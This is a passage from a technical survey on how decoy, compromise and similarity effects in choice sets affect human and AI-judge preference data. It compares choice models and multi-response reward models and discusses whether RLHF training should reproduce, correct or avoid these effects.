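A judge that scores each option on its own can't be influenced by the others. Rajput and colleagues tested this remedy by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Adding up to 126 other options changed the log ratio of the original two options' "yes" probabilities by less than 0.02. The questions could share a single call, because Jev's answer to one didn't depend on the other questions.

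But asking separate questions lowered accuracy. The option with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's top choice from the full list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% for separate questions and 84.9% for the list. Ties explain little of the gap. Even when the researchers counted every tie involving the right answer as correct, accuracy was only 78.5% for separate questions, compared with 85.4% for the list.

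The researchers also compared Jev with two smaller models. Kev-4B scores each option separately and converts the scores to probabilities. Qwen3.5-4B-Base receives the whole list of options in its prompt, and the researchers read off the probability it gives each option's name. The accuracy figures in the table cover only texts where both leading answers were plausible, so they are lower than the figures above.

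| Model | Typical shift from one added option | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B had the most stable odds and was the most accurate with two options, but its accuracy fell furthest as the list grew. It handled paraphrases almost as Plackett–Luce predicts, so a paraphrase of the wrong answer took probability from the right one. Separate scoring removes the influence of other options, but duplicates become a problem again when developers convert the scores into probabilities across a larger set. The three models differ in many ways besides how they score options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scoring.

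Separate scoring may reduce accuracy less in preference tasks. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the right response in 88.0% of pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, when it scored each response separately from 1 to 9, and in 90.5% when it compared the two directly. On MT-Bench, separate scoring reached 83.2%, which was 3.6 points below direct ranking of the full list. Each separate score was an average weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each number, which worked better than using only the most likely number.

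Separate scoring can be more accurate for a weaker judge. Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.3% on RewardBench when it scored each response separately, 76.8% when it scored both in one prompt, and 74.2% when it only named the better one. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing responses in one prompt requires a more capable model.

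## Which models let a response's score depend on the other responses?

The most general model of this kind is the universal logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden and his coauthors introduced in 1977. It keeps the exponential formula of the Plackett–Luce model but gives each response a separate score in every choice set:

P(a | S) = exp u(a, S) / Σ exp u(c, S), with the sum running over every c in S.

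The universal logit can fit any choice data, which also makes it useless for prediction, since the scores in one set put no limit on the scores in another. A practical model has to restrict how scores change between sets. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, do this by splitting the score into parts and dropping most of them:

u(a, S) = v(a) + Σ v(a | b) + Σ v(a | b, c) + …

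Here v(a) is a base score. The pairwise term v(a | b) is the amount that b's presence adds to a's score. The three-way term v(a | b, c) is whatever b and c add together beyond their separate effects. The first sum runs over the other responses in S, the second over pairs of them, and longer terms follow until one covers the whole set. Subtraction recovers the terms from the scores:

v(a | b) = u(a, {a, b}) − u(a, {a})

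v(a | b, c) = u(a, {a, b, c}) − u(a, {a, b}) − u(a, {a, c}) + u(a, {a}).

With only the base score, the model is Plackett–Luce. Each further layer of terms adds many parameters. The table shows the number of parameters that can affect choices.

| Terms in the model | 3 responses | 10 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base scores | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Base and pairwise | 5 | 89 | 379 |
| Base, pairwise and three-way | 5 | 404 | 3,609 |
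| All | 5 | 4,097 | 9,437,185 |

With only three responses, pairwise terms already make the model fully general.

### Which term produces each effect?

In the decoy example, annotators split evenly between A and B, but choose A 60% of the time, B 36% and D 4% when D is added. Suppose that, in pairs, they choose A over D 96% of the time and B over D 76% of the time. The following scores reproduce all four sets of choices.

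| Response | Base score | Added by A | Added by B | Added by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0 | 0.51 |
| B | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| D | −1.62 | −1.04 | 0.47 | – |

When A, B and D are all present, A scores 0.51, B scores 0 and D scores about −2.2. The exponentials of these scores are in the ratio 60 to 36 to 4. When D is absent, A and B both score 0, which gives an even split.

Modeling the similarity effect requires negative terms. If A and an exact copy of A each lower the other's score by log 2 (about 0.69), B keeps half of the choices and the two copies get a quarter each. But pairwise terms that work for two copies give the wrong shares when there are more. The table shows the copies' combined share when B is the only other response, which should stay at 50%.

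| Copies of A | Fixed scores | Pairwise terms, added up | Pairwise terms, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 43% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% | 59% |
| 8 | 89% | 6% | 70% |

Adding up the pairwise terms lowers the scores of copies in a large group too much, because each copy loses 0.69 for every other copy. Averaging the terms, as one of the neural networks below does, lowers the scores too little. With three copies, a three-way term of 0.29 for each copy would correct the sum. A mixture over annotator types gets the shares right without any set-dependent terms, so the similarity effect alone is a weak reason to use such terms.

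The sources disagree about the compromise effect. Seshadri and colleagues argue that pairwise terms can represent it. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DeepHalo, assign it to a three-way term, since the middle response gains from having an extreme on each side. With three responses, both descriptions fit the same data equally well. A fourth response can separate them, because pairwise effects on the log odds simply add up:

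log odds of a to b in S = log odds in the pair + Σ [v(a | z) − v(b | z)],

with the sum running over every other response z in S. Suppose a medium-length answer ties with some fourth answer, and still ties when either a short or a long answer is added. If it pulls ahead only when both are present, pairwise terms can't fit the data, because zero plus zero is zero.

Pairwise terms can still favor the middle option in a simpler way. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have equal base scores, and the short and long answers each lower the other's score by 0.5 because they're so different. The model then predicts an even split between any two of the answers, but when all three are offered, it predicts that the medium one will be chosen 45% of the time. Whether annotators' choices require a more complicated model is an empirical question.

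### The context-dependent model and its data requirements

Seshadri and colleagues keep the base scores and pairwise terms and merge them into one number, u(x, z), for each ordered pair of responses. The score of x in a set is the sum of u(x, z) over the other responses z in that set. They call this the context-dependent random utility model, although it isn't a random utility model in the usual sense. Its scores depend on the choice set, so it can violate regularity.

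For n responses, the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters. A version with fewer parameters gives each response two lists of r numbers, one for how other responses affect it and one for how it affects them. u(x, z) is then the dot product of x's first list and z's second. With 20 responses and r = 2, this takes 80 numbers instead of 379.

Choices from sets of a single size can't identify the model, however many choices are observed. Pairwise comparisons, the most common form of preference data, therefore can't identify it on their own. Observing choices from every set of two different sizes is enough, unless those sizes are pairs and the full collection. With only three responses, as in the decoy example, even pairs and the full set are enough.

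Developers could still fit the model to pairs by adding a penalty on large parameters, which picks out one solution among the many that fit. Seshadri and colleagues show that the penalty sets u(x, y) to half the log odds of x over y, and they suggest this may be the best one can hope for from pairs. But the penalty also creates context effects that nothing in the data supports. If the pairs follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the fitted model predicts that adding any third response multiplies the log odds between the first two by 1.5. Odds of 2 to 1 become 2.8 to 1, and with four responses they become 4 to 1.

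Given suitable data, the model provides a formal test of IIA by checking whether the pairwise terms improve the fit more than chance would. In simulations with six options, the test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. The same test based on the universal logit rejected IIA far too often unless the sample was large, because it had so many parameters.

Seshadri and colleagues applied their test to 5,029 commuting trips and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco area and rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues later compared several models on the same data and on hotel bookings. The table gives the average log loss on held-out choices, where lower is better.

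| Data | Fixed scores | Base and pairwise terms | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.748 |
| Shopping trips | 1.726 | 1.569 | 1.526 |
| Work trips | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.807 |

Pairwise terms account for 70% to 93% of DeepHalo's improvement over fixed scores. On the shopping-trip data, a DeepHalo model limited to low-order interactions fitted almost as well as the unrestricted version, with an in-sample loss of 1.534 compared with 1.533.

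These gains don't show that travelers respond to decoys. Someone whose choice set lacks a car probably doesn't own one, and such people may prefer buses to bicycles for reasons unrelated to the other options available. Seshadri and colleagues' model also beat mixtures of fixed-score models, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because an ordinary mixture assumes the same blend of people for every choice set. Random assignment of choice sets, as in Simonson's experiments, avoids the problem.

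### Models that work from features

Each response appears only once in most reward-model datasets, so a table of numbers for every pair of responses is useless there. The model has to calculate its terms from features of the responses, so that what it learns from some responses applies to new ones.

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proposes a simple model for pairs. Each feature has a fixed weight, but people use only the few features on which the two options differ most. With d features, the model has d weights and a rule for choosing features. For example, annotators might weigh accuracy, brevity and tone equally, but look only at the feature with the largest difference in each pair.

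| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| y | 3 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| z | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

Then x usually beats y on accuracy, y usually beats z on brevity and z usually beats x on tone. The pairwise choices form a cycle, even though the totals give a clear ranking with z first. Bower and Balzano treat the ranking by all features as the true one and try to recover it. The weights can be identified from pairs if the feature differences people use span the feature space. At a minimum, each feature has to matter in some pair.

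They trained the model on 5,150 comparisons of how compact US legislative districts look, covering 94 pairs of districts, and tested it on full rankings by other people. In six of seven test groups, the salient-feature model's rankings agreed better with people's rankings than those from Bradley–Terry with the same features. In one group, its average rank correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.06 for Bradley–Terry. On comparisons of shoes, the two models did about equally well.

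The basic model compares only two options. Bower and Balzano also outline an extension to larger sets, but a model that lets the set determine which features count won't necessarily produce the effects seen in people. Suppose the model uses only the feature that varies most across the set. If A rates 8 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, and B rates 5 and 8, brevity varies more, so B wins. Now add a third answer that rates 2 and 6. It is worse than B on both features but worse than A only on accuracy, so it should act as a decoy for B. But accuracy now varies most, so A wins.

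Pfannschmidt and colleagues use neural networks to learn how options affect one another. In their first network, FETA (First Evaluate Then Aggregate), an option's score is its base score plus the average of its pairwise terms, one for each other option in the set. Their worked example sums the pairwise terms instead of averaging them. Option a has a base score of 0.1 and gains 0.6 from b, 0.4 from c and nothing from d. Option b has a base score of 0.2 and gains nothing from a, 0.6 from c and 0.7 from d. So a beats b by 1.1 to 0.8 when the third option is c, but loses by 0.7 to 0.9 when it is d.

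Their second network, FATE (First Aggregate Then Evaluate), turns each option into a list of numbers, averages the lists to summarize the set, and computes each option's score from the option and the summary. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of options, while FETA's grows with the square. FATE mixes interactions of all orders, which makes it harder to interpret, but in principle it can divide votes correctly among any number of copies. The summary can include the fraction p of the set that is copies of A. Subtracting log p from each copy's score, and applying the same rule to B, keeps the split between A and B at 50:50.

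The table compares the F1 scores of the networks with those of the best of three methods that score each option separately. F1 is higher when a model picks more of the right options and fewer wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | FETA | FATE | Best context-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick every point that no other point dominates | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Pick the most common digit in a set of images | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
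| Expedia hotel searches | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Web search, first dataset | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Web search, second dataset | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The first result matters most for decoys, since a model of the attraction effect has to recognise dominance. But Pfannschmidt and colleagues built the first two tasks so that the right answer depends on the set. On the real data the advantage was small, and they conclude that those data contain only limited context-dependence.

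DeepHalo combines features with control over how many options can interact. It works in four steps:

1. A shared network turns each option's features into a list of numbers.
2. The model averages these lists over the whole set to get a short summary.
3. It uses the summary to adjust each option's list and adds the adjustment to the original.
4. After repeating the second and third steps, it converts each final list into a score.

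The first round of adjustment adds pairwise terms, the second adds three-way terms, and so on, so a developer who wants only pairwise terms stops after one round. A variant that squares the numbers between rounds reaches high-order terms much faster.

As with the simpler models, choice data don't identify every term separately, but they do identify how an added option shifts the log odds between two others. Zhang and colleagues show how to calculate that shift from the fitted network. In made-up data on soft drinks, DeepHalo correctly learned that adding Pepsi lowers the odds of choosing Coke over 7-Up or Sprite.

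They also tested DeepHalo on two larger datasets with features.

| Held-out log loss | London travel choices | Expedia hotel choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce with linear features | 0.864 | 2.624 |
| Best flexible context-free model | 0.683 | 2.576 |
| FATE | 0.677 | 2.552 |
| DeepHalo | 0.643 | 2.526 |

Better use of each option's own features explains about 80% of DeepHalo's gain over the linear model for travel and half of it for hotels. The remaining gain of 0.04 to 0.05 per choice is still far larger than the gain of about 0.001 from flexible models in Chatbot Arena, where voters saw only pairs. But the other options can again be clues about the person. If every hotel in a search is expensive, the traveler is probably less sensitive to price. Similarly, the other responses to a prompt could help a reward model infer what the user wants, which would improve its predictions even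 if annotators showed no context effects.

### Models that sound similar

Some recent alignment methods go beyond Bradley–Terry but still score each response independently of the others. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) trains language models directly on choices from sets of more than two responses or on partial rankings. Its framework assumes that each response's reward depends only on the prompt and that response. The rule that turns rewards into choices may depend on the set, but neither of the two rules the paper uses can produce an attraction effect.

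The first rule is Plackett–Luce, which implies IIA. The second, Mallows-RMJ, starts from a central ranking of the responses and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. A response's chance of being chosen is proportional to φ^k, where φ is a constant between 0 and 1 and k is the number of responses in the set that the central ranking places above it. With φ = 0.5, the top response A beats the next one, B, at odds of 2 to 1. Adding a response that ranks between them gives A 57%, the new response 29% and B 14%, so the odds of A to B rise to 4 to 1. This violates IIA, but A's share still falls from 67% to 57%. Regularity always holds, because every choice comes from one fixed distribution over rankings.

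General preference models deal with cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response as a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version the list has two entries, and the log odds of i over j are

s(i over j) = i₁ · j₂ − i₂ · j₁.

If the second entry is always 1, this reduces to i₁ − j₁, which is Bradley–Terry. If three responses instead lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, each beats the next with log odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time, which forms a cycle. In the researchers' tests on cyclic preferences, the general model was almost always right, while Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

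The formula contains only i and j, so it can't represent the effect of a third response. The weights that the paper calls context-dependent vary with the prompt, not with the other responses. Reward models that take two responses together as input and predict the winner can represent any pattern of pairwise choices, including the inconsistent pairs that a decoy like D produces with A and B, but they don't predict choices among three responses either.

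### Reward models that read several responses at once

Reward models that take in a whole set of responses can, in principle, represent all three effects. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one for questions about images and videos. The model joins the prompt and all the responses into one text, with a marker between responses, and processes it once. A small network converts the model's internal representation at the end of each response into a score. Training maximises the probability of the best response under the usual exponential formula. Because each score can depend on other responses, this is a universal logit calculated from text, with one complication.

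The order of the responses matters because the underlying language model uses a causal mask, so a response's score can depend on another response only if that response comes earlier. If the order is A, B, D, the decoy D can't affect the scores of A and B, and their odds are the same as they would be without it. If D comes first, it can change both scores, and if it comes between A and B, it can change only the later one. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training, which discourages the reward model from favoring a position but doesn't remove this asymmetry. When D comes last, the model, like a fixed-score model, must fit choices with and without D using the same gap between the scores of A and B.

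Joint scoring often improved accuracy. With the same training data, the joint version built on the language model Molmo2-4B averaged 64.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for a version that scored each response alone. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, but separate scoring was better on all three benchmarks that compared pairs of responses about images. The joint version was also up to 3.9 times as fast with four responses, because it processed the image or video only once. The two versions used different training losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the other responses.

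These experiments measure accuracy, speed and the quality of the language models that the scores help to train. They don't test whether a decoy changes the odds between two other responses, and it's unclear whether anyone has tested a multi-response reward model for that. A researcher could easily do so by scoring A and B with and without the decoy D, putting D first, and comparing the shift with that from an unrelated response of the same length. As a check on the method, the researcher could also put D last, where the shift should be zero.

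Yang and colleagues collected data that could show whether AI judges choose differently when they see four responses together than when they see them in pairs. They had 13 models pick the best of four responses in two ways, either directly from all four or by counting wins across all six pairs. On the image benchmark, GPT-5's accuracy was 87.5% for direct choices and 87.1% for pairs, while R1-Reward, a model trained to judge responses, scored 40.0% for direct choices and 58.8% for pairs. A judge that is equally accurate both ways could still make different mistakes each way. Comparing the two verdicts for each set of four, over repeated runs, would show how often they disagree.

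### Which comparison set should the score use?

A set-dependent reward model can score a response only when the other responses are specified, but a chatbot usually gives just one. Choice data can't provide a score for a response presented alone, because someone offered a single option always picks it.

Choices don't determine the base score v(a), which is by definition the score of a in a set of one. For any function h of a response, adding h(a) to every base score v(a) and h(b) to every pairwise term v(a | b) raises the score of each response in a given set by the same total, the sum of h over the whole set. Every choice probability therefore stays the same, but the base scores can become almost anything, depending on h.

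Developers therefore need a convention, and it can determine which response has the higher base score. In the decoy example above, A and B both had base scores of 0. Seshadri and colleagues' convention requires the effects of each added response to average zero across the others. With the same choices, this convention gives A a base score of 1.05 and B a base score of 0.30. A leads by 0.76, although annotators who see only A and B are evenly divided. This error is larger than the 0.51 lead that Plackett–Luce learns from the sets with the decoy.

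Multi-response reward models have the same problem. Yang and colleagues' model can score a single response, but during training the network could add the same arbitrary amount to every response's score without changing its predictions, because the later scores can draw on the first response. Bower and Balzano's model is an exception. Its base score uses all the features, and pairwise choices can identify the weights, but only if the model correctly specifies which features people ignore.

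Another option is to score each response by its log odds of beating a fixed reference. This avoids the arbitrary base score, but the scores depend on which reference is chosen. A and B are evenly matched against each other, but with D as the reference, A scores 3.18 and B scores 1.15. A leads by 2.03 because D is close to A.

Developers could also average each response's score over many comparison sets. If A and B appear together and D joins them half the time, A's average lead over B is 0.26. A fixed-score model trained on the same mixture of sets learns almost the same lead, 0.25. So averaging over sets that resemble the training data brings back most of the distortion that the set-dependent model had separated out. To remove it, developers have to average over different sets, such as sets where decoys for A and decoys for B are equally common.

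The table shows how each choice would affect the trained language model with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds. The annotators and their choices are the same in every row.

| Score used in training | A's lead over B | Odds of A to B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only A and B in the set | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Average over sets, half of them with D | 0.26 | 13 to 1 |
| A, B and D in every set | 0.51 | 165 to 1 |
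| Base score, Seshadri and colleagues' convention | 0.76 | about 1,900 to 1 |
| Log odds of beating D | 2.03 | over 600 million to 1 |

The first row works for two candidates. With many candidates, the pairwise results may not fit any single set of scores, so developers need a way to combine them. One approach trains the language model to maximise its average chance of beating responses from a fixed comparison model. Other responses on the screen then can't act as decoys, but the result still depends on which responses the comparison model tends to produce.

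*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns pairwise verdicts into rewards in two ways. In the first, the language model generates several responses to a prompt, an AI judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. In the second, the judge compares each response with a few fixed anchor responses, which takes fewer comparisons when the group is large. The trained model scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, compared with 35.8% when the judge's probabilities were used as rewards. Counting wins discards the size of each preference. If D were the only anchor, A and B would both beat it by majority and get the same reward. That happens to be right here, but a response that narrowly beats an anchor would also get the same reward as one that always beats it.

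In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the language model generates several responses to a prompt, and only the difference between each response's reward and the group's average matters. A reward model can score this comparison set jointly, and any constant it adds to every score cancels out. Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B using GRPO with groups of four responses. Joint scoring raised its win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for separate scoring.

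The comparison set then consists of the language model's current samples, so it changes during training. If the reward model has learned an attraction effect, weak samples raise the rewards of better samples in the same style, so the more common style again gains more often.

The same thing can happen after training, when a system generates several candidates and sends the user the highest-scoring one. Joint scoring could select A over B because D was among the candidates, even though the user never sees D. If the system shows the user all the candidates, as some tools for suggesting replies do, the user sees the whole comparison set.

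## Should a reward model reproduce these effects, correct them or avoid them?

The answer depends on why annotators' choices change. A chatbot user usually sees one response, so a preference that appears only beside a decoy doesn't help them unless the decoy revealed something true about the response. Psychologists and economists have proposed that people may be making errors, drawing sensible inferences from the options, or constructing their preferences while choosing. A reward model should correct errors and keep sensible inferences, but if preferences are constructed during the choice, there is no neutral choice set to use as a standard for correction.

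For most preference data, avoiding these effects during collection seems better than correcting or reproducing them later. Developers rarely have the standard they would need to correct the effects, and the inferences that would justify reproducing them often don't hold for sets of AI responses.

### If the effects are errors

In most attraction experiments, the target and competitor are about equally valuable, so people are no worse off if a decoy changes which one they choose. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used gambles of unequal value. For example, a 32% chance of 25 points is worth 8 points on average, and a 20% chance of 55 is worth 11. Each pair appeared repeatedly, sometimes with a decoy inferior to one gamble and sometimes with one inferior to the other.

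In the first experiment, the decoys changed people's choices when the gambles had equal value or differed by 3 points, but not reliably when they differed by 6 or 9. In a later experiment with written probabilities and payoffs, the effect persisted when one gamble was worth twice as much as the other and disappeared when it was worth four times as much. Some results for unequal gambles depended on excluding people who often chose the decoy. A dislike of risk can justify taking the gamble with the lower average payoff, but it can't explain switching gambles when only the decoy changes.

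If annotators behave similarly, decoys will mostly affect choices between responses of similar quality. Choosing the worse one then matters little to a user, but it may still damage the reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a public preference dataset. Reversing the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest ones left it largely intact. A decoy effect would probably reverse far fewer labels, but they would mostly be in close comparisons, where reversals do more damage.

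*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that gave people between 2 and 8 seconds to view three options. The attraction and compromise effects were weaker under time pressure, so carelessness doesn't seem to be their main cause, and asking annotators to slow down could strengthen them.

Easy comparisons are a more plausible cause. Farmer and colleagues describe eye-tracking data suggesting that people compare two options at a time on a single attribute. The target beats the decoy on both attributes, while the competitor beats it on only one. Someone who counts wins will therefore favor the target, even though its wins over the decoy are no evidence that it is better than the competitor.

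Correcting such errors requires a standard for which response is better. Developers can check the answer to a factual question. But when an annotator is choosing between prose and bullet points, developers can't simply treat the choice made with only those two responses as correct, because seeing a third may have helped the annotator notice something the other two left out.

Separate ratings aren't a neutral standard either, because people's order of preference can depend on whether they choose between options or evaluate each one separately. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* describes a well-established pattern in which many people choose a bet with a better chance of winning but put a higher price on one with a larger prize.

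### Reducing the weight of suspect labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a correction that keeps every label but gives suspect ones less influence. An AI judge estimates the probability q that a label reflects a cognitive bias. The label's weight is

w = σ(k(θ − q)),

where θ is the value of q at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes

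P(a over b) = σ(w · (r(a) − r(b))).

Suppose three annotators prefer a tempting wrong answer and one prefers the correct answer. If every label has a weight of 1, the best fit puts the correct answer's score behind by log 3, or about 1.10. If the three suspect labels each have a weight of 0.1 and the other label has a weight of 0.9, the correct answer is ahead by the same amount.

The researchers built training pairs from questions that had a correct answer and an answer typical of a particular bias. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The larger set of questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 30 biases selected mainly by how often they appear in management research.

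| Language model | Correct answers, larger dataset |
|---|---|
| Before training on the biased labels | 42.4% |
| Trained with equal weights | 1.8% |
| Trained with adjusted weights | 67.6% |

The method worked only where the judge could detect the bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, adjusted weights raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with equal weights. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point.

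Applying this method to decoys would be difficult. Horter and colleagues used known correct answers to choose k and θ, and they used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards. Developers have no such answers for two good responses in different styles. The judge's input also contained only the two responses and the label, and it would have to include the third response for the judge to flag a possible decoy effect. A smaller dataset in the study covers eight named biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, but none concerns added options.

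Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They argue that they do so only where many psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence is weaker for context effects, because researchers disagree about whether these effects are irrational.

### If annotators learn from the choice set

A shopper may know that they want slightly better quality than most people but not know what most people buy. The economist Birger Wernerfelt suggested in 1995 that such shoppers use the range of products available as a guide. Choosing a middle option is then a reasonable way to find a product that suits them.

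*The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997) tested how much of these effects inference explains. The researchers measured where people thought the available products stood on a scale of price and quality, then used those beliefs to predict the context effect that inference alone would produce. For the products in the experiment, the prediction accounted for about two thirds of the average size of a context effect, so other causes may also contribute.

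Product ranges can carry information because firms design them for customers. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) shows that the compromise effect can arise when consumers understand this and firms respond. A firm may even add an expensive product of excessive quality to influence sales of its other products. Bertini and Wathieu found that people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the range was crowded. They attribute this to people taking a crowded range as a sign that other buyers care about small differences in quality.

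The responses a language model produces can mislead annotators about what a question needs. An annotator who sees three long answers may conclude that the question needs detail, when the model may write long answers to everything. If developers train the same model on choices influenced by that conclusion, they can reinforce its habit of writing long answers.

The inference that Howes and colleagues propose doesn't depend on markets, so it could also apply to the context effects researchers have found in honeybees and slime moulds. Similarly, *Preference reversal or limited sampling?* (Natenzon, 2016) suggests that female túngara frogs may be acting rationally on limited information when they change their choice of mate after another male is added.

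Suppose an annotator can't tell whether A or B is better but can see that A is better than D. If the three responses' values are independent draws from one distribution, all six orders are equally likely at first. Three of them put A above D: ABD, ADB and BAD. A beats B in two of those three, so

P(A is better than B, given that A is better than D) = 2/3.

Howes and colleagues' full model combines noisy estimates of each gamble's value with noisy observations of which gamble has the higher probability or payoff. In simulations, a chooser who used both earned more than one who used only the value estimates, and also showed attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The attraction effect disappeared when the value estimates were exact, which fits Farmer and colleagues' finding that decoys matter less when one gamble is clearly better.

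The model predicts that the target's share will fall when people can see, but not choose, an option that beats the target. One lottery experiment found this, but several tests with consumer products found the opposite.

When the argument is applied to preference data, its weakest premise is that D is an independent draw. Suppose an annotator can pick the better of A and B 60% of the time from their own reading. If D is an independent response of the same general quality, choosing A because it beats D would raise their accuracy to 67%. But if someone made D by damaging a copy of A, A would beat D however good A was, and choosing A for that reason would lower their accuracy to 50%.

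Independent samples from a language model may satisfy the premise reasonably well. Even then, the annotator doesn't need to make this inference, because the dataset can include the comparison between A and D separately. Fitting the reward model to that comparison already tends to raise A's score, so the same evidence is counted twice if the annotator also uses it to decide between A and B.

A rational chooser's choices also overstate the evidence. Someone whose only clue is that A beats D should choose A every time, even though A is better only two thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would fit these unanimous choices as an enormous difference in quality. Collecting the comparisons separately keeps the information while reducing both problems.

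### If annotators construct preferences while choosing

Paul Slovic (1995) and John Payne and colleagues (1993) argued that people often have no complete order of preference before they choose, and form one while choosing, from whichever considerations seem relevant. On this view, adding D makes some considerations more prominent, and neither the choice from the pair nor the choice from the set of three reveals a preference that existed beforehand.

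In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to preference data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as ratings with no real preference behind them and 14 as constructed preferences. But PRISM participants often rated several responses together, so some of the differences could be context effects. Comparing the other responses shown on each occasion would help to identify them.

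Wu found that annotators also rarely notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses. On a fifth of the trials, the next page asked them to justify their choice but showed the response they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps. This may partly reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text, since the page didn't show both responses again. Earlier experiments with faces more strongly support the idea that preferences are constructed, because similar swaps influenced people's later choices.

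*Learning What to Want* proposes a test of whether a changed choice reflects a constructed preference or learning about one's own stable tastes. After D has changed someone's choice between A and B, the experimenter offers A and B alone again. The person should keep the new preference if they have learned something lasting about their tastes, and return to the old one if their preference depends on the set of options. The paper interprets repeated context effects as evidence that preferences depend on the set.

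Farmer and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, since the effect appeared in averages over 256 choices in which the same pairs kept returning with different decoys. But someone making the inference that Howes and colleagues describe would also keep changing their choice, because they have to judge the gambles afresh each time. In Huber, Payne and Puto's two-week retest, students chose much the same way with and without the decoys, but they may have remembered their earlier answers.

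Even if no choice set is neutral, developers can choose more useful ones, such as sets that resemble the situation in which people will use the response. When users see only one response, a pair is the smallest set that still gives annotators a choice. Using pairs is a practical convention and doesn't reveal a truer preference than larger sets would.

Developers could also try to filter out unstable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

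The changed verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who gives nearly every prompt the maximum rating will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering improves reward models. Filtering could also miss context effects entirely, because an annotator who always favors A when D is present will be consistent when shown the same set again.

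Wu suggests recording annotators' confidence, repeating comparisons to check consistency, and having annotators state their criteria before they choose. Stating criteria first could strengthen the attraction effect, as rating an attribute before choosing may have done in one of Frederick and colleagues' experiments.

Another approach is to make annotators behave more like the statistical model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Some models of preference assume that people favor the path that earned more points, while others assume they favor the path with better decisions.

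Training people to use one of these criteria brought their choices closer to it, and changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. But in a follow-up, training for one of the criteria didn't carry over to a new task, perhaps because it was too tiring. The study didn't test context effects. In Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment, an explicit warning made no significant difference on average to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Training annotators to keep their odds constant would make their data fit Bradley–Terry better, but the better fit wouldn't show that their judgments had improved.

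### Counting only preferences that hold in every choice set

Economists face a similar problem when they judge welfare from inconsistent choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to count a preference for x over y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. In their notation,

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

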